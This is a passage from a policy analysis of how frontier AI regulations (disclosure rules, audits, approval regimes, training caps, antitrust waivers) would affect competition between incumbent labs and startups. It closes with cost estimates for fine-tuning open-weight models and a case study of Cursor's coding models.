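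The FRONTIER Act would end that advantage much sooner. The laboratory has already passed the $1 billion spending test, so only the revenue test keeps it out of the large tier. If it began selling $5 million of services a month, its total would pass $50 million in the eleventh month. It would then have 90 days from the next monthly count to write a framework, register and hire an auditor. Its revenue would be $60 million a year, still far below the states' $500 million threshold.

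The laboratory might enter the large tier even earlier, because the bill does not define "gross revenues". At 4% interest, $3 billion in the bank would earn $10 million a month. If that interest counted as revenue, the laboratory could become a large developer within half a year of raising the money, even with no customers. Adding a sentence to the bill could clarify whether interest counts.

The laboratory would also lose every exemption if Google bought control of it, because Google's revenue would then count as the laboratory's. An investor with a minority stake and no control would not have this effect. The rule prevents a rich company from avoiding its duties by putting its research in a subsidiary, but it also gives a challenger slightly more reason to stay independent.

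### How a fixed threshold drifts

A compute threshold that covers only the leading developers today will soon cover smaller companies too, because falling computing prices let them cross it (see the previous section). Renting chips for a training run just over 10^25 FLOP, enough to trigger the strict European duties, already costs only about $14 million.

The largest training runs also grow further past a fixed threshold each year. If they grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threshold that equals the largest run when it is set would be 4% of the largest run two years later and 0.8% after three. The law would then cover companies far behind the frontier as well as those at it.

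In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the 10^26 threshold, with 90% confidence in each range. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so the forecast implies a roughly three- to tenfold increase.

Counts above 10^26 are less reliable because the leading companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are among the clearest public cases. The true number is probably much higher than outsiders can confirm.

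Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. Their median forecast was steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so most of the growth in their other counts must come from models well behind the leaders. They forecast models rather than developers, and one company can train many models. A hundred models above the threshold might belong to 15 developers or to 50, and the ladder argument depends on the number of developers.

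Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, developers could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model three years later with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below both the American threshold and the EU's lower one, and only about a third more than DeepSeek used for V3.

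Over time, a fixed threshold covers more companies that are behind the frontier and misses some models that would once have seemed dangerous. Missing those models helps competition, because an entrant with better methods can match earlier leading models without triggering any duties, but it harms safety. California's legislators seem to have expected this. They wrote in the statute's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

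The harm from drift depends on the duties a company takes on when it crosses the threshold. In the American states, a small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP has to publish a page of basic facts and report serious incidents. In the EU, a company that crosses 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, whatever its revenue. If the small American developer Arcee trained a model with about eight times the computation it used for Trinity Large, it would come under the EU duties but still be far below the American threshold. Drift is therefore already a practical concern under EU law, but mostly a future one under American law.

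Inflation can also lower revenue thresholds in real terms. None of the state laws adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation, so if prices rose by 3% a year, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Growth in the AI market could matter more if $500 million in sales became normal for a second-tier developer.

### Who can move the thresholds?

In the states, only legislators can change the definitions. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations to legislators each year, and it must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply. Knowing this in advance would help investors plan. Regulators in New York and Illinois will also recommend changes in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

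The European Commission can change the EU thresholds itself as algorithms and hardware improve. It could raise them to exempt small companies, or lower them to cover capable models trained with little computation.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. Officials would have to consider the cost of training, the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, and inflation. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after it was published.

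This prevents regulators from extending the law to small companies by lowering a threshold, but it does not guarantee that the thresholds will rise. At the recent pace of growth, the largest training runs could become 25 times as big in the two years between reviews. If better algorithms made small models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Do the exemptions protect startups?

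Startups and their investors complain that exemptions do not fully protect them. When California enacted SB 53, Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at a16z, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for startups but argued that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing startups out and entrenching the largest companies. Opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had made a similar argument.

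The complaint is partly about startups that grow large enough to be covered. A startup that plans to stay small can rely on an exemption, but investors fund base-model developers because they expect them to become large. They will therefore value a developer less now if it would face these duties later. A company may also have to prepare before it reaches the threshold, since the laws in California and New York give a newly large developer no grace period for its framework.

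The exemptions might also change. California's findings raise the possibility of covering smaller companies later, and New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements. A founder raising money for five years of work cannot be sure that the current exemptions will still apply.

Even an exempt company has to check each state's law to learn that it is exempt. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

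Supporters of the laws can reply that the remaining burden is very small. Compute is easy to estimate before training, so a startup at 10^24 FLOP can confirm in a few minutes that the frontier laws do not apply to it. Schruers's examples were about age verification and definitions of AI products, where state laws differ much more than the frontier laws do. The revenue tests use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company will usually know in advance that its status will change. The New York and Illinois laws both state that they create no private right of action, so private plaintiffs cannot use them to sue a startup.

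Investors also discount future duties, so an audit that begins only after a startup succeeds would deter a few marginal projects but not many.

The reply is convincing for the state laws as they stand. It is weaker for Europe, where a company with no revenue can face the full set of duties, and for the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, where one missed report could expose a small company to fines of up to $1 million a day. The states exempt small developers from their fines, and exempting the Act's lowest tier from the daily fines would remove most of the difference between the Act and the state laws.

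## Would approval rules or training caps entrench incumbents more than disclosure rules?

Approval rules are more likely than disclosure rules to keep newcomers out, because a regulator can delay or refuse a model, and either can hurt a startup far more than paperwork. Training caps could help or hurt newcomers. A cap that bound every company equally would help those that are behind, but a cap that only licensed companies could exceed would probably entrench the leaders more than any other kind of rule.

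### The main proposals

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

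Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The hypothetical laboratory from the previous section, with no revenue and $1.5 billion of spending over two years, would be exempt. Under the framework, an agency could fine developers, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. One suggested safeguard would let the agency act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would require it to go to court first.

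The principles Amodei published on 30 November cover more stages of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include "speed limits" that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models only for safety work, and an agency could extend that period. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing but has not proposed values for them.

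An actual bill might be much weaker. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complains that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first voluntarily share frontier models with the body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United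 States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most restrictive proposal on 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

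| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limits | Relief for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | 10^25 FLOP, plus a test of revenue or spending | An agency, perhaps through the courts, using outside evaluations | First evaluation within six months of the law; no deadline for the agency | Exempt below the revenue and spending tests |
| Amodei, November | Frontier companies; capability thresholds not yet set | Regulators | 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors | Exempt, though with no numerical line |
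| Hassabis, July | Scores on a set of benchmarks | An industry-funded standards body with federal oversight | Up to 30 days before release | Exempt only if the model is below the frontier |
| Sanders and Casar, September | "Advanced AI", and a definition of superintelligence | A new cabinet-level agency | Pause until the agency and its rules are ready | None in the summary |

Anthropic's framework would not apply to a company until it was rich, even if it had built a frontier model. But Hassabis's plan would subject a startup to review as soon as its model reached the frontier, which is also when it would begin to threaten the incumbents.

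### The risk of refusal

The hypothetical startup from earlier sections has an expected surplus of $50 million. A $10 million compliance cost reduces that surplus by a fifth, but a one-in-five chance of being refused approval reduces it by four-fifths. The average payoff falls from $200 million to $160 million, while the startup still spends $150 million on training and launch. A one-in-four chance of refusal reduces the expected surplus to zero.

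A refusal does much less damage if it comes before training. If the regulator turns down one plan in five before the startup has spent anything, the expected surplus is 80% of $50 million, or $40 million. In this respect, Amodei's November principles could harm newcomers less than a review just before release.

However, an agency cannot test a model before it is trained, so in deciding whether to allow a training run it would have to rely more on the company's plans, staff and record, and incumbents have longer records. Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts that a regulator will answer a familiar company sooner, even without favouring it. Although a newcomer might lose less from each refusal, it might be refused more often.

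A government can examine models before release without having the power to block them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models but would not require its approval, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The agency would share nonbinding guidance with developers. A startup would have to prepare for the tests, but its investors would not have to worry that officials might forbid the product.

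### Queues for review

Reviews take longer when several developers want one at the same time. If applications arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the average wait before a single review team can start is

s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where s is the length of a review and u is the share of the time that the team is busy. The table applies this to a team that needs 30 days for each model.

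| Models submitted per year | Share of time busy | Average wait before review | Total, including review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 29 days | 59 days |
| 10 | 82% | 69 days | 99 days |
| 11 | 90% | 141 days | 171 days |

Three extra models a year almost triple the total delay. After paying $10 million for compliance, the hypothetical startup can afford to wait five months, or about 150 days. It would enter the market if the team received 10 models a year, but not 11.

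A single team would not be enough. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, but one team can finish only 12 reviews a year. More teams would shorten the queue, if the regulator could staff them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing an OpenAI proposal for federal regulation, concluded that policymakers still had to build most of what such a regime would need, including ways to measure models and institutions to assess them.

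A legal deadline would help startups more than a promise of quick reviews. If the law treated silence after 30 days as approval, a startup would know the longest possible delay and could raise enough money to cover it. But the regulator might refuse more models because it had not had time to understand them, so the deadline would work only if the regulator had enough staff.

### Who writes the tests?

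Incumbents know the most about frontier models, so any regulator will want their advice. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would at first consult the leading labs when developing its tests, and industry would provide most of its funding. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

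This could happen without bad faith. Hassabis wants tests to check that models produce human-readable text as they reason, so that people can follow their thinking. That seems sensible for current models. But a newcomer might compete with a model that reasons differently, and a rule written around the incumbents' designs would fail that model even if its developer had another way to check that it was safe. OpenAI accepts that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

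Companies that help write the test questions could train their models to do well on them, perhaps unintentionally. Hassabis therefore wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, and would put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly argues for including governments and civil society when AI companies offer to help write standards.

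Incumbents' existing relationships with evaluators would give them an advantage even if the tests were fair. According to aicentral, US government evaluators have completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that provided early access. These companies' staff know whom to call, which evidence the evaluators find convincing, and how to set up secure access. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, mainly to stop developers from choosing lenient ones. This would also make it harder for incumbents to reserve the best evaluators.

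### Discretion can hurt incumbents too

Officials with wide discretion do not always use it to help large companies. In June 2026, a US government action briefly suspended access to Anthropic's newest models.

The episode is evidence against the idea that large AI companies control their regulators, but it does not show that regulators' discretion affects large and small companies equally. Anthropic went public five months later and raised $81 billion, while a startup that had just released its only product might not have survived a suspension of the same length.

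Anthropic's framework would limit the agency's discretion by requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and by giving developers a quick appeal to the courts. Both would protect newcomers from favouritism, though large companies can more easily bear the added expense of a lawsuit. A small company would be better off if the agency had to prove its case before blocking a model than if the company had to sue to get its model released.

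### What happened in China?

Since August 2023, China has required approval for public AI services that could influence public opinion, and many companies have obtained it. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require providers of these services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

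The first companies approved, at the end of August 2023, included the startups Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as well as the large companies Baidu and ByteDance. Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, opened its model to the public about two weeks later. So an approval rule does not necessarily close a market to startups, and officials who want domestic competition can approve them quickly.

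Applicants could also find the process slow and hard to understand. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies for advice, and needed months to pass. Companies that only add a registered model to their own product can use a simpler local procedure, and 105 applications had gone through it by the end of 2024. The local procedure is cheaper, but it gives these companies a reason to build on a model from a company that already has approval.

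These figures are limited evidence about entrenchment. They count services, and one company can register several, so the number of companies is smaller. They omit companies that gave up or never applied. China also blocks or lacks many leading American services, which leaves domestic startups more room than an American entrant would have.

Most importantly, the Chinese system governs public release more than training. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a startup can train a model, publish research and raise money before it applies. The tests concentrate on a service's output, including politically forbidden content, and a company can correct many failures with filters or further fine-tuning. An American regulator that refused permission to train a base model, or found its safeguards against biological weapons inadequate, could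 impose a much longer delay. China's experience is therefore better evidence about Hassabis's 30-day review than about Amodei's power to block training.

### A training cap, worked through

Suppose the leading company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, and a follower has trained one with 2 × 10^25, a fiftieth as much. Both have been increasing their largest training runs fivefold each year. The government then bans anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the largest model each company could sell two years later.

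| Rule | Leader (FLOP) | Follower (FLOP) | Leader's advantage in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times |
| Cap; existing models stay on sale | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 times |
| Cap; larger models withdrawn | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| Cap; only the leader has a licence to exceed it | 2.5 × 10^28 | 10^26 | 250 times |

If existing models stay on sale, the cap preserves a tenfold lead that the follower cannot close by buying more chips, though without a cap the gap would have been fiftyfold. A closer rival has the most to lose. For example, a company that had trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP might be about to overtake the leader in training compute with a run of 2 × 10^27, which the cap would block.

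Better methods would shrink the lead over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a new 10^26 model could match the old 10^27 model in about 27 months. But a cap might slow that progress, since researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale. The leader could also distil its old model into new, smaller ones. Followers might be unable to do the same if the leader limited access to the old model.

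If the government makes companies withdraw their larger models, the follower catches up in a year, spending about $140 million on rented chips. But customers would lose products they depend on, so legislators would face great pressure to exempt existing models. Also, no one could withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

If only the leader has a licence, its advantage grows fivefold each year, but followers might qualify too. The proposals from Amodei and OpenAI to stop at successive capability thresholds until safeguards improve could also widen or narrow the leader's advantage. The leader would reach each threshold first and might have to stop while it worked out how to satisfy the regulator. Followers could copy its solution and catch up if it published it, but if it kept the solution secret, it could move on while each follower stopped to solve the same problem.

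The Sanders-Casar bill combines two of the cases in the table. Its pause could work like a cap that leaves existing models on sale. The leaders would keep their revenue, while a startup that had not yet trained its first model would have nothing to sell. At $8 million a month, the invented startup's $50 million surplus would run out in a little over six months, and the new agency's rules could take years, as the pollution limits for cement plants did. The permanent ban on superintelligence would work more like a cap with withdrawals, because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any banned system, and the leaders would probably be the first to have one.

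### What a compute cap would not equalise

A cap on each training run would not limit most research spending, because final runs account for only a small part of it. A company with a large budget could keep testing ideas below the cap, while a startup could afford only a few attempts.

Secret methods would matter more under a training cap. If the leader's methods were three times as efficient as everyone else's, its 10^26 FLOP model would perform like a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model from a competitor. Without a cap, the competitor could compensate by using three times as many chips, but under a cap it would have to discover the methods itself, hire people who knew them, or wait for someone to publish them.

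The leader would also keep its data and customers. A developer learns from customers' requests where its model fails, and uses their payments to finance the next one. Large businesses may have spent months connecting the leader's model to their own systems, and may not switch to a rival's model that is only equally good.

Companies need computing power to run models as well as to train them. Many models give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer, so the company with the most chips can offer a better service even if its base model is the same size as its competitors'. A startup that rented just enough computing power to train a model up to the cap would still have less than OpenAI for running it.

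### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could help developers that are behind. Companies could presumably sell a new model during the wait if regulators had cleared its release, but they couldn't use it to develop the next one. If the new model would have doubled the pace of a company's research, a 90-day wait would set the research back by 45 days. That is a substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

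The effect on competition depends on what the law means by "much more capable". If the law compared a new model with the best one available from any company, only the leader would have to wait. If it compared the model with the same company's previous one, a follower that made a large jump would have to wait too, even if it was only catching up. The law would also need to cover customers. Otherwise a competitor could rent the leader's new model for its own research while the leader was not allowed to use it.

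### When does an agreed slowdown become a cartel?

Developers could also slow down by agreement, without a law. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

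American law makes the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some types automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the legal risk of an agreement to pause depends on its design.

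- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so the legal risk is low.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. It may still look like a joint restriction, because one company's failed test can stop another company's work.
- If the companies formally agree to pause together, a court might condemn the agreement automatically as a limit on output.

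The features that would make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Companies need to know that their competitors have stopped, so they want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement.

A good motive may not be a defence in an antitrust case. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output overall and is lawful as a necessary part of a beneficial collaboration. No court has yet settled the question for AI.

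Companies can also misuse cooperation on safety to avoid competing over it. Clubic cites European carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Their fines totaled about $1 billion. AI developers that agreed on a common safety standard could similarly treat it as a maximum.

### What would an antitrust waiver change?

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The exemption would let them make binding promises to each other without risking years of litigation and triple damages. Existing joint-research laws offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

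Antitrust officials are doubtful about an exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks companies can already collaborate legitimately on safety without one. New official guidance might be enough to let them share test results or warnings about dangerous behaviour. Mondaq notes that a 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information is a model, but it covers technical threats and does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

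An agreement to slow down would harm customers, who would wait longer for better models, but it would not necessarily harm newcomers. In the cap example, the leader uses fifty times as much training compute as the follower. Suppose the leading companies agreed to double their largest runs each year instead of increasing them fivefold, while the follower stayed outside the agreement and kept growing fivefold. The gap would fall to eightfold in two years and close in a little over four.

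Companies that do not join can take advantage of the members' restraint, which is a familiar weakness of cartels. The members would therefore want the rule to apply to everyone. Safety is also a good reason to apply it to everyone, since a slowdown does little good if a less careful company takes the lead. Ferguson's worry about combining regulation with an exemption is strongest here, because if the incumbents could privately agree on a pace and regulators then imposed it on everyone, newcomers would have to obey limits they had no part in choosing.

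A law that required the slowdown would need no waiver, as Felstead points out, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Legislators could also exempt followers until those companies came close to the frontier, which incumbents would have little reason to do in a private agreement.

### Ranking the four kinds of rule

The table ranks the rules from least to most likely to reduce entry, assuming that each applies to every company training a frontier model.

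| Rank | Rule | Main burden on a newcomer | What would change its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure | Staff time, with published estimates up to about $1.5 million | Heavy fines for small mistakes, or customers who become liable for choosing an unfamiliar developer |
| 2 | Audit | Fees and a possible shortage of auditors | A standard based on Anthropic's $200 million a year would make it worse than a quick approval process |
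| 3 | Approval | Refusal and delay | Deadlines, published tests and appeals would bring it close to an audit; unlimited discretion could make it the worst |
| 4 | Training cap | No way to overtake the leaders by training a larger model | A cap that applied equally and withdrew larger models could move it to first |

Disclosure rules fairly clearly entrench incumbents less than audits do, because an audit usually adds an outside fee to the cost of writing a safety plan. Approval rules entrench them more than audits do, because even a moderate chance of refusal hurts the hypothetical startup more than a $10 million audit does. China's experience suggests that the difference can be small if officials want startups to succeed.

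The ranking of caps is the least certain. They come last because any cap that became law would probably leave existing models on sale or let some companies exceed it. Legislators would find it hard to take away products that millions of people use, and both Amodei and OpenAI want developers to be able to continue once they have adequate safeguards. Without such exceptions, a cap would be the only one of the four rules to directly reduce the leaders' advantage.

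Exemptions can matter more than the kind of rule. Anthropic's framework includes a power to block models, but the hypothetical laboratory would be exempt from it. The same laboratory would have to meet the strict duties in the EU's AI Act, even though the Act requires no approval before release.

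## Can smaller firms compete by fine-tuning open-weight models?

Rules on training base models would hurt a small firm less if it can build a good product from another company's model. This already works in applications such as coding tools. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, and the result placed third in an independent ranking of coding agents. Making the most capable general model this way is much harder. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones on one broad index, and they were eight to ten months behind on private tests earlier in 2026. Small firms also depend on companies continuing to release good open-weight models.

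### Five ways to adapt a model

A legal software firm might start from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It could adapt the model using any of five methods and would probably combine several.

Continued pretraining repeats the original training procedure on specialised text, such as millions of contracts and court decisions. This mainly adds knowledge, but it can also damage the model's general abilities, so developers usually mix in some ordinary text.

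Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more likely. A few thousand pairs can teach a model to follow a firm's format or cite cases properly. The examples usually cost far more than the computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that CoCounsel, a legal assistant based on OpenAI's technology, needed about 30,000 legal questions, which lawyers and engineers refined over six months. If ten people did that work at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $1 million.

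Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. A network stores its parameters in grids of numbers called matrices, and a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every one. LoRA freezes them and trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which the developer adds to the original. The thin matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters in total, about 0.8% as many as the original. The rank of this update is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

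LoRA mostly saves memory. Ordinary training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the algorithm keeps a correction and running averages for each one. For the legal firm's model, that comes to 512 gigabytes, which is more than six H100 chips can hold. Frozen parameters need only 2 bytes each, or 64 gigabytes in total, which fits on one chip with a little room to spare. Computation falls by only about a third, since every token still passes through the whole network.

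In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. This suits coding because a developer can run the code against tests, but legal arguments are harder to grade automatically.

Distillation works like supervised fine-tuning, except that a stronger model writes the answers. Closed developers object to rivals using their models this way.

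The table estimates the legal firm's computing cost for each method, using the same H100 as before, at 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour. The amounts of training are illustrative. In reinforcement learning, the chips are assumed to run at 5% of peak speed while the model writes its attempts, because producing text one token at a time leaves them waiting for data. The teacher for distillation is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, which costs $10 per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

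| Method | Amount of training | Computation (FLOP) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^22 | $27,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 800,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens | 4.1 × 10^21 | $16,000 |
| Distillation | 4 billion tokens, used twice | 1.5 × 10^21 | $2,100, plus $40,000 for the teacher's answers |
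| Supervised fine-tuning | 30,000 examples of 2,000 tokens, used three times | 3.5 × 10^19 | $48 |
| Same examples with LoRA | As above | 2.3 × 10^19 | $32 |

Each method costs about 1% or less of the price of training the model from scratch. That covers only one successful attempt, though, and most companies need many attempts.

### What small fine-tuned models can do

Some of the best fine-tuning results have been cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 to rent for that long. The model then scored 57% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 45% for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier. The competition has only 30 questions, so the lead was three or four questions.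 On graduate-level science questions, where knowledge matters more, the small model scored 60%, against 73% for o1-preview.

Small models seem to gain more from distillation, which trains them on a stronger model's outputs, than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model in 2025. Reinforcement learning brought the model's score on a mathematics competition to 47%, while distillation from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, brought it to 73%.

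Longer tasks have been harder. In July 2025, the Agentica research project and the cloud company Together AI used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,500 programming tasks. Training took six days on 64 H100s, or about $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model had solved 23% of real software problems on its first attempt, and after training it solved 42%, a large gain for the money. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released weeks earlier, solved about 73%. An engineer could use either model for small edits, but would have to correct the Qwen model far more often if it worked alone.

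Larger open-weight models still outperform smaller ones in 2026. In September, the best open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 40 on a general index, 23 points below the best of any size, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model. A company could improve these general models' scores on its own task by fine-tuning them.

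### Cursor's coding models

The clearest commercial example, Cursor's Composer 2 coding model, is much bigger. Cursor launched it on 19 March 2026 without naming the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. After users identified the base, the Chinese developer Moonshot confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that it was Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor had used it under a commercial partnership. Cursor has also confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

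Rush describes the two stages of training in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor first continued pretraining Moonshot's base model on code-heavy data. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own editor, so the model trained with the tools it would have in the finished product. Cursor launched Composer 2 just 51 days after Moonshot released the base model.

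Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base model, Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task, and concludes that it rivals GPT-5.5 at coding. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, ten points below GPT-5.5. Cursor therefore seems to have made up most of that difference in coding, the one area its customers pay for.

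Only about a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, according to a Cursor executive quoted in Best AI Tools' *Cursor reveals its new Composer 2 coding model*. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor's share would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cost at least $24 million at the H100 prices above, and more if the chips ran slowly during reinforcement learning. Arcee spent less than that, including salaries, to train four models.

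Fine-tuning projects range from a $14 experiment to one larger than most open-weight training runs. A small firm can easily afford to adapt a model to a narrow job. Matching the leaders in a market as competitive as coding may take tens of millions of dollars, though the firm still avoids paying for the base model and the research behind it.

### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model inherits the gap between that model and the closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of this gap, using an Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress on one continuous scale. On 3 December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's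 Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

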